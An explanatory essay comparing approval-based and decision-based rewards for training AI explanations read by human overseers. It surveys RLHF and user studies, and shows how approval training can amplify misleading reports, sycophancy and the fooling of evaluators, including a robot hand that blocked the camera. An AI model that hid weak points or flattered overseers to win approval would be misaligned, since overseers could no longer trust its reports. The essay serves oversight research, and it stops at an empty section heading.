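# Training AI explanations for an overseer's approval or for correct decisions

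## Two ways to score an explanation written for a human who must decide

Many AI systems advise people who make the final decision. For example, a radiology model flags a scan and describes the suspicious region, or a coding agent proposes to delete a directory and gives its reasons. The overseer is the person who reads the recommendation and its explanation, together called the report, and then accepts or rejects the recommendation.

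To train a model to write better reports, developers need a way to score them, and they have more than one option. An approval reward scores a report by how good people say it seems when they read it. A decision reward scores it by whether people who have read it go on to decide correctly. The two always favour the same reports only if the people giving the ratings can tell whether a report led to the right choice, and in human oversight of AI they often cannot.

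### The overseer's position

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) describes having the AI advise first and the human then decide as the dominant way to deploy predictive AI alongside human experts. This is partly because a court or an employer can hold a doctor, but not an algorithm, responsible for a diagnosis. The European AI Act also calls for human oversight in high-stakes uses. But this arrangement leaves the human alone to separate good advice from bad, and people do it poorly. They reject much accurate advice and accept much inaccurate advice.

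An agent may have read hundreds of documents before it recommends a supplier, and the overseer has ten minutes to decide. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, says an overseer should know the state of the system and its surroundings, the risks, the available interventions and their likely consequences. It distinguishes between relevant cues the overseer cannot access and those the overseer can access but does not notice. An overseer who has only a short report and cannot inspect the agent's work cannot see a sign of trouble that the report omits, and will probably miss one buried in its ninth paragraph.

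Psychologists developed signal detection theory to study how people pick out a signal from noise. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) applies it to an overseer who must accept or reject a recommendation, and distinguishes two quantities. *Sensitivity* is how well the overseer can tell flawed recommendations from sound ones. The *criterion* is how much evidence of a problem she needs before she rejects a recommendation. A report can change either one. If she becomes warier of every recommendation, her criterion drops, and she catches more errors but also rejects more sound recommendations. Only an increase in sensitivity lets her catch more errors without rejecting more sound recommendations.

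Accepting a wrong recommendation is called overreliance. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) gives the example of a doctor wrongly accepting an AI diagnosis without checking whether it fits the patient's symptoms. Rejecting correct advice is called underreliance, and *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) holds that users should avoid both. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) defines overreliance more narrowly: a person over-relies only if she first reached the correct answer alone and then switched to the AI's wrong one. This definition isolates the AI's influence, but it assumes that the person had her own answer. An overseer who is given a finished recommendation about a database she has never seen may not have one, so the broader definition suits her case better.

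The corresponding measure is the false positive rate, the share of wrong outputs that human evaluators accept as correct. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) uses it to test whether a standard training method makes a model's errors harder to spot. Because the rate is calculated only over wrong outputs, a reviewer who approves everything has a false positive rate of 100%, however few errors she sees.

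Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. Most of the commands are probably harmless, so the figure alone proves little. The company also ran a more informative test, in which 1,053 paid testers worked through a coding session where one request had been swapped for a plainly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers stopped it, which gives a false positive rate (dangerous commands approved) of about 86%. These numbers call for some caution, because Anthropic published them to justify replacing manual approval with an automatic check, and the test put nobody's real files at risk. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. Plans differ from single commands in many ways besides the amount of text,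 so the comparison cannot show that fuller explanations cause closer scrutiny. It does show that the same people accept or reject at very different rates depending on what they are shown.

### How ratings become a reward

The usual way to train a model on human ratings is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It has three steps: collect ratings of the model's outputs, train a second model to predict those ratings, and train the first model to produce outputs with high predicted ratings.

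In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), for example, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues trained language models at OpenAI to summarise Reddit posts. They showed hired labellers a post with two summaries and asked which was better, and they published a dataset of 64,832 such comparisons. Much of the method's appeal is that a labeller who could not write an excellent summary may still recognise the better of two.

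They then fitted a *reward model*, a network that takes a post x and a summary z and returns a single number r(x, z). Its training loss for each comparison is

−log σ( r(x, preferred summary) − r(x, other summary) ),

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The loss is small when the reward model gives the preferred summary a much higher number. A difference of zero amounts to a prediction that labellers will split evenly; a difference of 2 amounts to a prediction that about 88% of them will choose the higher-scoring summary. In effect the reward model is a forecaster of labellers' choices.

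In the last step they trained the summarising model by reinforcement learning, which means that the model produced summaries, received a number for each, and shifted towards whatever earned higher numbers. The number was

r(x, z) − β log[ π(z | x) / π₀(z | x) ],

where π(z | x) is the probability that the model in training gives to summary z, π₀(z | x) is the probability that the original model gave to it, and β sets the weight of the second term. That term is a penalty for drifting away from the original model. It keeps the outputs varied, and it keeps them close to the kind of text on which the reward model learned its job, since its forecasts may be worthless for text of a very different sort.

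Labellers preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to the human-written reference summaries 61% of the time, against 43% for a model ten times larger that had only imitated human examples. The loop dates back at least to *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), which ran the same three processes at the same time, with people comparing pairs of short segments of an agent's behaviour. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a review from a statistical point of view, still sets out the sequence of comparisons, reward model and optimisation.

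The reward model, however, learns what people approve of. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, class this among the limitations that no refinement of RLHF can fully remove, because a model can exploit any difference between what is good and what people judge to be good. Wen and colleagues make the same point by separating three rewards: the correctness of the output, which developers want; the rating from a human with limited time; and the automatic stand-in for that rating, which training uses. Each of the last two is an imperfect substitute for the one before it, and the stand-in reproduces the human's blind spots along with their good judgement.

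Stiennon and colleagues knew of the problem. In an earlier project, labellers had given high marks to summaries that the researchers thought fairly poor. So this time they trained the labellers, answered their questions in a shared chat room and monitored their agreement. Labellers then agreed with researchers 77% of the time, about as often as researchers agreed with one another (73%). This remedy worked, but it depended on the labellers being able to read the post being summarised. An overseer rating a report on three hours of an agent's work is more like someone grading a summary without seeing the post.

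The second and third steps don't require ratings. In the first step, a developer could instead record whether each reader decided correctly, then fit a model to predict that and run the same optimisation. The choice between approval and decision reward is therefore a choice of what to record after a person reads the explanation.

### Explanations that name an alternative

Reports can differ in what they explain as well as in how well they explain it. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2017) surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science on how people explain things to one another. His leading conclusion was that explanations are contrastive. People who ask why something happened nearly always want to know why it happened instead of something else, even when they don't name the alternative. A contrastive explanation gives the reason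 one event (the fact) occurred rather than another (the foil).

Suppose a mechanic tells a customer that her car needs new brake pads, and she asks why. If she is considering waiting until the next service, a good answer is that the pads have two millimetres left and will not last that long. If she is instead wondering whether to replace the discs too, as her neighbour just did, that answer is true but useless. She needs to hear that her discs are still within tolerance. The recommendation and the car are the same in both cases, but the foil, the alternative she has in mind, is different.

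Most AI explanations have no foil. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2025) calls them *unilateral*, meaning that they list only the considerations in favour of the AI's choice. In the paper's example, a system recommends treatment P because it addresses symptoms X, Y and Z, but does not mention that other treatments may address some of those symptoms too. This omission is serious for an overseer because rejecting a recommendation means choosing something else, even if only to wait. A list of P's merits does not help her decide unless she knows which of them the alternatives share.

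Miller also stresses that people do not expect a complete list of causes, only one or two that the explainer has selected. A short report has to be selective too. An author who wants to please the reader can pick the considerations that make the recommendation look strongest, while one who wants to inform her can pick those that decide between the recommendation and its closest alternative, including the one that would reverse the recommendation.

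### The two rewards defined

Some notation makes the comparison exact. Let x be the case, including whatever the AI has seen and the overseer has not. Let z be the report. Let d(x, z) be the decision, accept or reject, that the overseer makes in case x after reading z, and let y be the correct decision: accept if the recommendation is right, reject if it is wrong. Then

approval reward = E[ rating of z in case x ]

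decision reward = E[ u( d(x, z), y ) ]

where E stands for the average over readers, who differ, and u is a rule that scores a decision against the correct one. The simplest rule gives 1 for a match and 0 for a mismatch, in which case the decision reward is just the reader's accuracy. The correct decision y appears nowhere in the approval reward. It can influence a rating only by way of the rater's own beliefs about it.

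Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, fully formalise the decision-based approach, though for evaluating explanations rather than training models to write them. They start from a set of possible actions, a set of possible states of the world and a utility for each pairing of action and state. They then define the *behavioural value* of an explanation as people's average utility with the explanation minus their average utility with the same information but no explanation. This value can be zero or negative. They complain that researchers too often evaluate explanations in other ways, such as by asking users how interpretable they found them, and they cite a meta-analysis of 370 studies of AI-assisted decisions in which explanations did not significantly improve decision quality.

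Their reanalysis of two earlier experiments illustrates such a measurement. In one, people had to detect fake hotel reviews, which they did badly without help. Highlighting the words that had influenced the AI's prediction raised their accuracy by 10 percentage points. In the other, people judged whether product reviews were positive, and no type of explanation made much difference; one lowered accuracy by 2 points on beer reviews. So the value of an explanation depends heavily on what its readers could already do. In the fake-review task, even highlighting words at random raised accuracy by 7 points. A decision reward would have scored random highlights almost as highly as genuine ones, because it credits whatever improves the decision, whether or not the text reflects the AI's actual reasons.

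One of their theorems is that an explanation computed from the AI's inputs and its prediction cannot help an ideal reasoner who already has both, because it contains nothing new. Such explanations can still help people, who are not ideal reasoners and cannot draw everything out of the raw data. The overseer also typically lacks some of the inputs, so a report can give her facts that she did not have. The decision reward therefore depends on the limits of the particular reader whose d is in the formula, and a report that serves an expert may fail a novice.

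The two rewards agree if raters can see whether a report led to the right choice and give higher marks the more often it does. Both rewards then put any two reports in the same order, so a developer could use whichever was cheaper. Raters come close to meeting this condition when they can check the answer quickly, as with a sum or a train connection, but they are far from it when they can't see the evidence. Casper and colleagues observe that humans cannot give informative feedback if the examples they are shown leave out part of the state of the world, and that limited time or poor attention can have the same effect even when all the information is there. Raters then have to judge by something else, such as how clear the report is, how confident it sounds, or whether it agrees with what they already thought.

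A decision reward has its own practical weakness because it requires someone to know y. Guo and colleagues say that their framework applies wherever one can define a true state of the world, but computing the reward also requires someone to observe that state. Their running example is a physician deciding whether to order a biopsy, who learns whether the disease was there only if she orders it. Similarly, an overseer can usually see the outcome of a recommendation only if somebody acts on it. A trainer who wants to score rejections as well therefore needs cases with answers known in advance.

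### A worked example

Suppose a developer is choosing between two styles of report for an AI agent that makes recommendations (the numbers here are invented). Report A is fluent and confident, and lists every reason in favour of the recommendation. Readers rate it 4.5 out of 5, and after reading it the overseer accepts every recommendation. Report B includes the best alternative and the ways the recommendation might be wrong. Readers find it harder to read and rate it 3.8, but after reading it the overseer accepts 95% of the right recommendations and rejects 60% of the wrong ones.

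A gets a higher approval reward, 4.5 to 3.8, and the margin is the same however good the agent's recommendations are. RLHF on these ratings would push the model towards A.

The decision reward depends on p, the share of the agent's recommendations that are right. With A, the overseer is correct exactly when the agent is, so her accuracy is p. With B, her accuracy is 0.95p + 0.60(1 − p), which simplifies to 0.60 + 0.35p. If 80% of recommendations are right, A, the better-liked report, yields 80% correct decisions and B yields 88%.

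If 95% of recommendations are right, the order reverses. A yields 95% correct decisions and B yields 93.25%. They are equal when p, the share of recommendations that are right, satisfies p = 0.60 + 0.35p, so p = 12/13, or about 92.3%.

A report that helps the overseer catch errors can still lower her accuracy, because she also rejects some correct recommendations. When 95% of recommendations are right, a hundred cases contain 5 wrong ones, of which she rejects 3, and 95 right ones, of which she rejects 4.75. Most of her rejections are therefore mistakes, and she would be more accurate if she accepted every recommendation. She breaks even when exactly half of her rejections are justified.

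Accuracy counts all mistakes equally, but mistakes in oversight are rarely equally serious. Deleting the wrong database is worse than postponing a harmless clean-up. Suppose a wrong acceptance carries a penalty of 10 and a wrong rejection a penalty of 1. When 95% of recommendations are right, a reader given A accepts 5 wrong ones per hundred cases, for a penalty of 50. A reader given B accepts 2 wrong ones and rejects 4.75 sound ones, for a penalty of 20 + 4.75 = 24.75. B's penalty is now about half of A's, although neither report's effect on the reader has changed.

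| Recommendations that are right | Correct decisions, A | Correct decisions, B | Share of B's rejections that are justified | Cost per 100 cases, A | Cost per 100 cases, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 88% | 75% | 200 | 84 |
| 92.3% | 92.3% | 92.3% | 50% | 76.9 | 35.4 |
| 95% | 95% | 93.25% | 38.7% | 50 | 24.75 |
| 99.2% | 99.2% | 94.7% | 9.1% | 8.3 | 8.3 |

With these weights on the two errors, A does as well as B only when the agent is right about 99.2% of the time. If the agent is right 95% of the time, B is the better report whenever a wrong acceptance is weighted more than about 1.6 times as heavily as a wrong rejection.

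The table assumes that the overseer's habits stay the same in every row, but real overseers would adapt. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) shows how the best decision threshold depends on how often the thing to be detected occurs, how sensitive the detector is, and the ratio of costs and benefits. An overseer who knew that the agent was nearly always right would demand stronger evidence before rejecting a recommendation. With the costs above, she should reject a recommendation whenever its chance of being wrong exceeds 1 in 11. If only accuracy counted, the threshold would be 1 in 2.

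### When accuracy rewards blind trust

Approval can favour the worse report, as it does in the example when the model is right 80% of the time. But a reward based on plain decision accuracy can also favour a report that removes the overseer's judgement altogether. When the model is right 95% of the time, it can raise its reward by writing reports like B that persuade the overseer to accept everything, even if they convey no facts about the case. In signal detection terms, such reports shift her criterion and reduce her sensitivity to zero.

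The same arithmetic applies to real data. Berger and colleagues compared ordinary AI advice with a procedure in which a human and an AI judge each case independently and a second human breaks any tie. Across ten datasets, the AI was right 77% of the time. When it was right, the independent procedure reached the correct answer 10.4 percentage points more often than people who received advice. When the AI was wrong, the procedure was correct 11.9 points less often. Overall, the procedure was 4.45 points more accurate because the AI was right much more often than it was wrong. A rough calculation from these figures suggests that this advantage would disappear if accepting a wrong AI answer did about three times as much harm as rejecting a right one. That ratio is implausible for some of the tasks, such as judging beer reviews, but may be realistic for diagnosing skin cancer, where the harm depends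 on whether the AI's error is a missed cancer or a false alarm.

The same arithmetic makes the word "overreliance" hard to apply. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* that researchers often find that human-AI teams do worse than the AI alone, which suggests that people rely on it too little, and then find that most of the loss comes from accepting wrong advice, which suggests that they rely on it too much. Similarly, the overseer with report B at 95% right would do better to accept everything, even though she already accepts 40% of the errors.

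They solve this by separating how often a person follows the AI from how well she chooses when to follow it. A simplified version works for report B. Out of a hundred recommendations, the overseer rejects 7.75, of which 3 are wrong and 4.75 are sound, and she accepts the other 2 wrong ones, so she makes 6.75 mistakes. If she rejected just as many but chose perfectly, she would catch all 5 wrong ones and make 2.75 mistakes. This means 2.75 of her mistakes come from rejecting too often, and the other 4 come from choosing badly which ones to reject. Telling her how reliable the agent is might prevent the first kind, but only a more informative report or a more attentive reader will prevent the second.

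Guo and colleagues also insist on a baseline, the better of always following the AI and always following the human. This is a useful check for a trainer. Report A leads the overseer to accept every recommendation, so it never does better than automatic acceptance at any value of p. When most recommendations in a batch are correct, a high decision score is therefore weak evidence that the explanations helped, unless the trainer first subtracts what the overseer would have scored by accepting them all.

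Some of the remedies are simple. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes that past research often measures reliance on good and bad outputs separately. This would expose report A, which has a perfect record on right recommendations but a false positive rate of 100%. A trainer can also include more wrong recommendations in the training cases. If half of them were wrong and the reader stayed the same, A would score 50% and B 77.5%. Another option is to make the scoring rule u reflect how bad each kind of error is, as in the example. If the reader gives a probability instead of a verdict, the trainer can use a proper scoring rule for a similar purpose. Under such a rule, stating one's true belief earns the best expected score. All of these remedies require somebody to decide how much worse it is to accept a bad recommendation than to refuse a good one,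 which can't be determined from the ratings or the accuracy figures.

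## Whether explanations people like lead them to decide correctly

Ratings are much cheaper to collect than decisions with known right answers. If the explanations people liked best were also the ones that helped them most, a developer could train on approval and get good decisions too. Several user studies recorded both what people thought of an explanation and how well they did after reading it. Nobody had trained the explanations on either measure, so the studies show how the two relate before training exploits any gap between them.

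### Loan applications

In *The Role of Explanation Styles and Perceived Accuracy on Decision Making*, Chae, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked 179 people to accept or reject four loan applications with advice from a model, which was right about two and wrong about two. Participants decided once after seeing the model's prediction and again after seeing an explanation in one of three styles: the features that most influenced the prediction, an if-then rule that covered the application, or a counterfactual, meaning changes to the application that would have led to a different prediction. The researchers told half the participants that the model was 96% accurate and the other half that it was 63% accurate. At the end, everyone rated their satisfaction with the explanations from 1 to 5.

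| Explanation | Satisfaction, group told 96% | Satisfaction, group told 63% | Correct decisions before (of 4) | Correct decisions after (of 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| If-then rule | 3.80 | 3.61 | 2.33 | 2.38 |
| Important features | 3.66 | 3.39 | 2.13 | 2.33 |
| Counterfactual | 3.41 | 3.19 | 2.07 | 2.38 |

The last two columns combine the two groups, weighted by size. People liked counterfactuals least, but their decisions improved significantly only after this style, by 0.31 of a decision out of four. Chae and colleagues suggest that counterfactuals may improve performance but reduce satisfaction.

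The evidence for such a trade-off is thin. The researchers compared the readers of each style of explanation before and after they read it, but did not compare one style with another. They also report no significance test for satisfaction. The people who saw counterfactuals started with lower scores than the people who saw rules, and afterwards only matched them. Nobody did very well, since someone who accepted all four predictions would have scored 2.

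One of the figures also looks wrong. Most of the gain came from the counterfactual readers who believed that the model was 63% accurate. According to the paper, they made 2.84 correct decisions on average and agreed with the model 3.48 times. These averages add up to 6.32, but the sum can't exceed 6. Each reader made four decisions, and the model was right in two of them. When the model is right, a decision can count as both correct and in agreement, but when it is wrong, a decision can count only as one or the other. The study is therefore weak evidence that unpopular explanations work better, though it gives no sign that popular ones do.

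In *From Philosophy to Interfaces*, Sovrano and Vitali (2021) also found higher performance alongside lower satisfaction. They based their tool on the philosopher Peter Achinstein's theory that explaining something means answering a person's question in a way that produces understanding. They tested it with a copy of an IBM credit system, in which a customer called John wants to know why the bank refused him a loan. One group of 48 people read a fixed explanation and could search the web. Another 49 could click on terms in the explanation to open overviews that answered questions such as why, how and what for. Everyone then answered seven factual questions, such as which kind of credit inquiry can affect John's score, and filled in a usability questionnaire.

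The group with the tool gave more correct answers (p = 0.036, one-sided). It was also less satisfied, but that difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.245). This is weak evidence that the two measures conflict, and the seven questions tested knowledge rather than decisions. The groups did clearly differ on one questionnaire item, with people finding the tool more cumbersome (p = 0.004). Sovrano and Vitali point out that people paid to complete a survey want to finish quickly, and may mark down an explanation that takes effort to explore. An overseer with forty requests in her queue has much the same incentive.

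### Favourite explanations and the AI's mistakes

In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) found a clearer divergence. They showed people 24 photographs of meals and asked whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients on each plate. A simulated AI recommended answers, three quarters of which were correct. Of the 102 participants in the analysis, 65 saw explanations. For half of the meals, the explanation listed the main ingredients the AI had recognised, and for the other half it showed four similar plates with known fat content.

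Participants trusted the AI that gave ingredient lists more than the one that showed similar plates (3.68 against 3.44 out of 5), and 63% preferred it. Their overall accuracy was about the same with both. When the AI was wrong, however, they answered correctly 63% of the time with the similar plates and only 48% with the lists. When it was right, they did slightly better with the lists, 81% to 78%, but the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers repeated the experiment and got the same main results.

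The difference does not show in the overall scores because only a quarter of the recommendations were wrong. If half had been wrong and people had behaved the same way, they would have decided correctly 70.5% of the time with the similar plates and 64.5% with the lists.

People's preferences also depended on what they were doing. In another experiment, Buçinca and colleagues told 183 people the true fat content and asked them to predict what the AI would decide. These people preferred the similar plates, by 62% to 38%, although they predicted equally well with either kind of explanation. Eight of the eleven people who made the original decisions while thinking aloud also preferred the similar plates. The researchers suspect that predicting the AI, or talking through one's reasoning, makes people study an explanation that they would otherwise skim. A paid labeller whose whole job is to compare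 explanations probably studies them more closely than an overseer with other work to do. The explanation the labeller prefers may therefore be neither the one the overseer would prefer nor the one that helps her most.

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) is the largest of these studies, with 1,626 participants. They judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered questions from a law school admission test. The researchers chose cases on which the AI was about as accurate as people working alone (84% on reviews and 65% on the law school questions), so that blindly accepting its recommendations would not be the best strategy. Some participants saw only the AI's recommendation and its confidence, while others also saw an explanation.

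Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on any of the tasks. On beer reviews, for instance, people were right 89% of the time without an explanation and 88% with the standard one. Explanations mostly made people more likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong.

Bansal and colleagues also tried to improve the explanations by hand. For each review, one of them picked out a short, convincing phrase in favour of each answer. On beer reviews, 53% of participants called these explanations useful, against 38% for the automatic ones; on book reviews, the figures were 50% and 40%. The researchers had not planned to compare these ratings and did not test the differences, and with about 100 people per version, a gap of ten points could be chance. Still, choosing phrases because they convince is as close as any of these experiments comes to tuning explanations for approval,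 and it did not significantly improve accuracy. People also gave low usefulness ratings to explanations that argued for the second most likely answer as well as the first, although in a pilot study these had caused less overreliance than explanations of the first answer alone.

### What the questionnaires ask

Researchers have measured "satisfaction" by asking different questions. Sovrano and Vitali adapted the System Usability Scale, a standard questionnaire about how easy a product is to use. Bansal and colleagues asked people whether the explanations had helped them solve the task. In *Proxy Tasks*, participants rated how much they agreed with statements such as "I trust this AI to assess the fat content of food."

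*MetaExplainer* (2025) tests a tool that generates several types of explanation. Its 20 participants rated statements such as "I like using the system for decision-making." More than 90% responded positively on trust and curiosity, although the tally seems to count neutral answers as positive. Only 67% were positive about whether the tool met their overall needs, mainly because participants still had doubts about how it worked. One curiosity item asks whether participants wanted to know why the AI did not make some other decision (a foil). This measures their desire for a comparison but does not test whether they understood the one they got.

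A person can sincerely agree with all of these statements and still accept every wrong recommendation, because she may not know that an explanation she found helpful led her to the wrong answer. High trust is good only if the AI is reliable, but a trust scale gives the same score either way. Buçinca and colleagues cite an experiment by Lakkaraju and Bastani in which people trusted a biased model almost ten times as much when misleading explanations hid the bias as when truthful ones revealed it. The misleading explanations would score much higher on a trust questionnaire.

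Confidence is easier to check if people state it as a probability. If someone says she is 90% sure of each of a hundred answers and 55 are right, she is overconfident by 35 percentage points.

### Longer explanations and more confident readers

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, collected probabilities of this kind from 301 people. Participants read a language model's answer to an exam or trivia question, together with its explanation, and estimated the chance that the answer was right. The study measured how often a randomly chosen right answer received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 50%, and people who read the models' ordinary explanations reached about 60%. The probabilities that the models themselves assigned to their answers gave 75% to 78%, so the models had information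 about their own reliability that was missing from their explanations.

In a second round, the researchers varied the length of the explanations. The long versions typically had between 64 and 115 words, depending on the model. The shortest had about nine words and gave only the answer and a phrase about how sure the model was. People were more confident in answers with long explanations, but they were no better at telling the right ones from the wrong ones. They scored 54% with the long versions and 57% with the shortest, a difference small enough to be due to chance. If labellers give higher marks to explanations that make them feel surer, which is plausible though this experiment did not test it, an approval reward would favour longer explanations even when the extra length doesn't help people judge the answers.

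Phrases about certainty, unlike length, could carry useful information. The researchers selected responses whose wording ("not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure") matched the model's own confidence. When people read these, their estimates of whether the model was right were closer to the truth and better separated right answers from wrong ones than when they read ordinary explanations. But their own answers to the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate.

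This is probably because most participants did not know the subjects. They chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they overrode it, they were right in 33% of cases, while the model's answer would have been right in 39%. A participant could realise that answer A was doubtful without knowing whether to pick B, C or D. An overseer can reject a recommendation without knowing the best alternative, but she then has the same problem of choosing one.

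In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), people who checked claims with a model's explanation were less confident in both their correct and incorrect judgements than people who were shown retrieved evidence. Users were still overconfident: their average confidence in wrong judgements was above 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1.

### When liking and accuracy rise together

The two measures also agree in one comparison from the meal experiment. People who saw either kind of explanation trusted the AI more than the 19 people who saw only its recommendations (3.56 against 3.17), and found it more helpful. They also got more answers right (74% against 68%). People were right to value having an explanation, though the kind they preferred was worse at exposing the AI's errors.

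Part of the reason may be that the reader can check the evidence herself. In one example, the AI had mistaken churros with chocolate sauce for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce. Anyone who compared the photograph with the four supposedly similar plates could see the mistake without knowing how the AI worked. A list of ingredients also lets a reader catch an error, but she has to compare words with a picture, and the researchers suspect that many people did not bother.

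Knowledge of the subject seems to help too. In the study by Bansal and colleagues, the AI's mistakes on book reviews were mostly on ones that people found easy. When the AI was wrong about book reviews, explaining its answer raised people's accuracy by about 5 percentage points, but when it was wrong about beer reviews or law school questions, explanations lowered accuracy. Participants also learned after each decision whether they had been right, and many of those judging book reviews said they had come to ignore the AI. In contrast, most people knew too little about the exam questions that Steyvers and colleagues used to check the model's answers against their own knowledge. The tasks also differed in other ways, so the role of expertise is an inference.

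More time helps less reliably. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, the correlation between time and accuracy was only 0.10. Among people who had only the model's explanation, it was −0.54, so those who took longer tended to be less accurate. Perhaps people took longer when they were confused, or rereading a persuasive but wrong explanation didn't help. More time probably helps readers more when they have something to check the explanation against.

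In *Engaging with AI*, Chen, Luo and Sra (2025) had 108 people each answer 20 questions about planning meals for diabetes. Participants first answered alone, then saw the AI's suggestion, and then received one of six kinds of support, such as a written explanation or a display of the AI's confidence. Wrong suggestions swayed people about as often as right ones. Wrong suggestions led people to abandon 94 of 203 correct answers (46%), and right ones led them to correct 200 of 481 mistakes (42%).

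Seeing the AI's confidence improved people's accuracy (p = 0.004). They also rated the AI as more accurate than they had before, but their satisfaction and trust did not change significantly. Satisfaction scores therefore reflected little of the benefit, although with only 18 people in each group, the study could have missed a moderate rise. The effect of explanations is harder to judge, because the paper attributes better decisions to written explanations in its abstract but to visual ones in part of its results.

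### How strong the relation is

Across the wider literature, explanations raise trust a little. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined 90 studies and found a correlation of about 0.20 between how explainable an AI system was and how much people trusted it, which accounts for about 4% of the variation in trust. The meta-analysis that Guo and colleagues cite found that explanations did not significantly improve decisions. The two reviews cover different studies, so comparing them doesn't show whether the explanations that raised trust most also improved accuracy most.

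Labellers in RLHF usually choose between two outputs, so comparisons between one explanation and another matter most for an approval reward. The better-liked explanations did not lead to significantly more correct decisions in any of these experiments, and in the meal experiment they led to significantly fewer when the AI was wrong. These results do not show that better-liked explanations generally lead to worse decisions, because many of the differences in liking were small or untested, the less popular explanations were rarely better overall, and most participants were online workers with little at stake.

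A simple model shows what a weak relation would mean for training. Suppose that ratings and usefulness for decisions each follow a bell curve across a large set of reports, with a correlation of ρ between them (technically, a joint normal distribution). If one draws two reports at random, the one with the higher rating is also the more useful one with probability

1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π.

With ρ = 0.8 this comes to about 80%, with ρ = 0.5 to 67%, and with ρ = 0.2 to 56%, which is not much better than tossing a coin. The experiments compared too few explanations to estimate ρ, but their results would be unsurprising if ρ were 0.2 or lower, and hard to explain if it were 0.8.

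## How training for approval can favour convincing errors

A weak relation between ratings and usefulness matters because training repeatedly shifts a model towards whatever scores highest. It would matter little if developers only compared a handful of explanations. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure stops being a good one once people make it their target. For ratings, the law has a mild form and a severe one.

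The bell-curve model from the preceding section shows the mild form. If someone draws 100 reports at random and keeps the highest-rated one, its rating will on average be 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. If the correlation between rating and usefulness is 0.8, the chosen report will be about 2 standard deviations more useful than average. If the correlation is 0.2, it will be only about half a standard deviation more useful. Most of the gain in rating then doesn't carry over to usefulness, but selecting for approval still beats picking at random. In the severe form, misleading reports are overrepresented among the very highest-rated ones, so selecting harder makes the reports worse.

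### From a missed error to a trained habit

Suppose an agent has made a wrong recommendation and can write a report that either discloses the weak point or covers it with a convincing argument. Hurried labellers prefer the convincing report 73% of the time (an invented figure). A reward model that fits their choices will score that report 1 point higher, because a 1-point difference corresponds to a 73% chance of being chosen.

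Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse what happens next. If training fully optimises the reward with its penalty for drifting from the original model, the result is

π(z | x) ∝ π₀(z | x) · exp( r(x, z) / β ),

where β is again the weight of the penalty. Training multiplies the original probability of each report by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. If the original model wrote the convincing kind 5% of the time, the trained model writes it 28% of the time with β = 0.5, and 74% of the time with β = 0.25. If labellers had instead preferred the honest kind 73% of the time, training with β = 0.5 would have cut the convincing kind from 5% to 0.7%. Optimisation therefore amplifies the labellers' habits, whether those are good or bad.

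Training makes a behaviour more common exactly when the behaviour is positively correlated with exp(r/β) among the original model's outputs. The exponential gives so much weight to very high scores that, under strong optimisation, a few misleading reports with very high rewards can make misleading reports more common, even if such reports score badly on average. A developer who compares only average scores could miss this increase.

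Most labellers can also prefer the wrong answer in most comparisons without making the reward model favour wrong answers on average. Suppose labellers compare ten pairs of answers, and in each pair one answer agrees with a user's false belief and the other corrects it. They choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time in nine pairs, but only 1% of the time in the tenth. The reward model fits the difference between two answers' scores to the log-odds of the labellers' choices, so the one strong rejection outweighs the nine mild preferences, and the correcting answers score slightly higher on average.

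Shapira and colleagues tested whether publicly available reward models favour responses that agree with a user's mistake. They took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, and for each one generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the agreeing responses received the higher average score. When the researchers then generated several responses and kept the one with the highest reward, agreement with the user's mistake rose on those questions and fell on the others. Optimising the reward therefore made the answers to most of the questions more truthful.

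### Fooling the reward model and fooling people

One way a model can earn an undeserved reward is by producing text that the reward model scores highly but people would dislike, such as a summary stuffed with phrases that happened to appear in good examples. Developers can detect this by showing the new outputs to people, and fix it by adding their ratings to the training data.

It may also find text that people themselves rate too highly. New ratings then confirm the high scores, and a more accurate reward model reproduces the mistake more closely. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) cites as a precedent an early case in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. The hand learned to place itself between the ball and the camera, so that it looked to the evaluators as if it had succeeded.

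Telling these two failures apart requires measuring human approval and correctness separately, before and after training. If the reward rises but human approval does not, the model has exploited flaws in the reward model. If approval rises but correctness does not, the model has probably misled people. Wen and colleagues designed their experiment to detect this second failure.

### Raters who see only part of what happened

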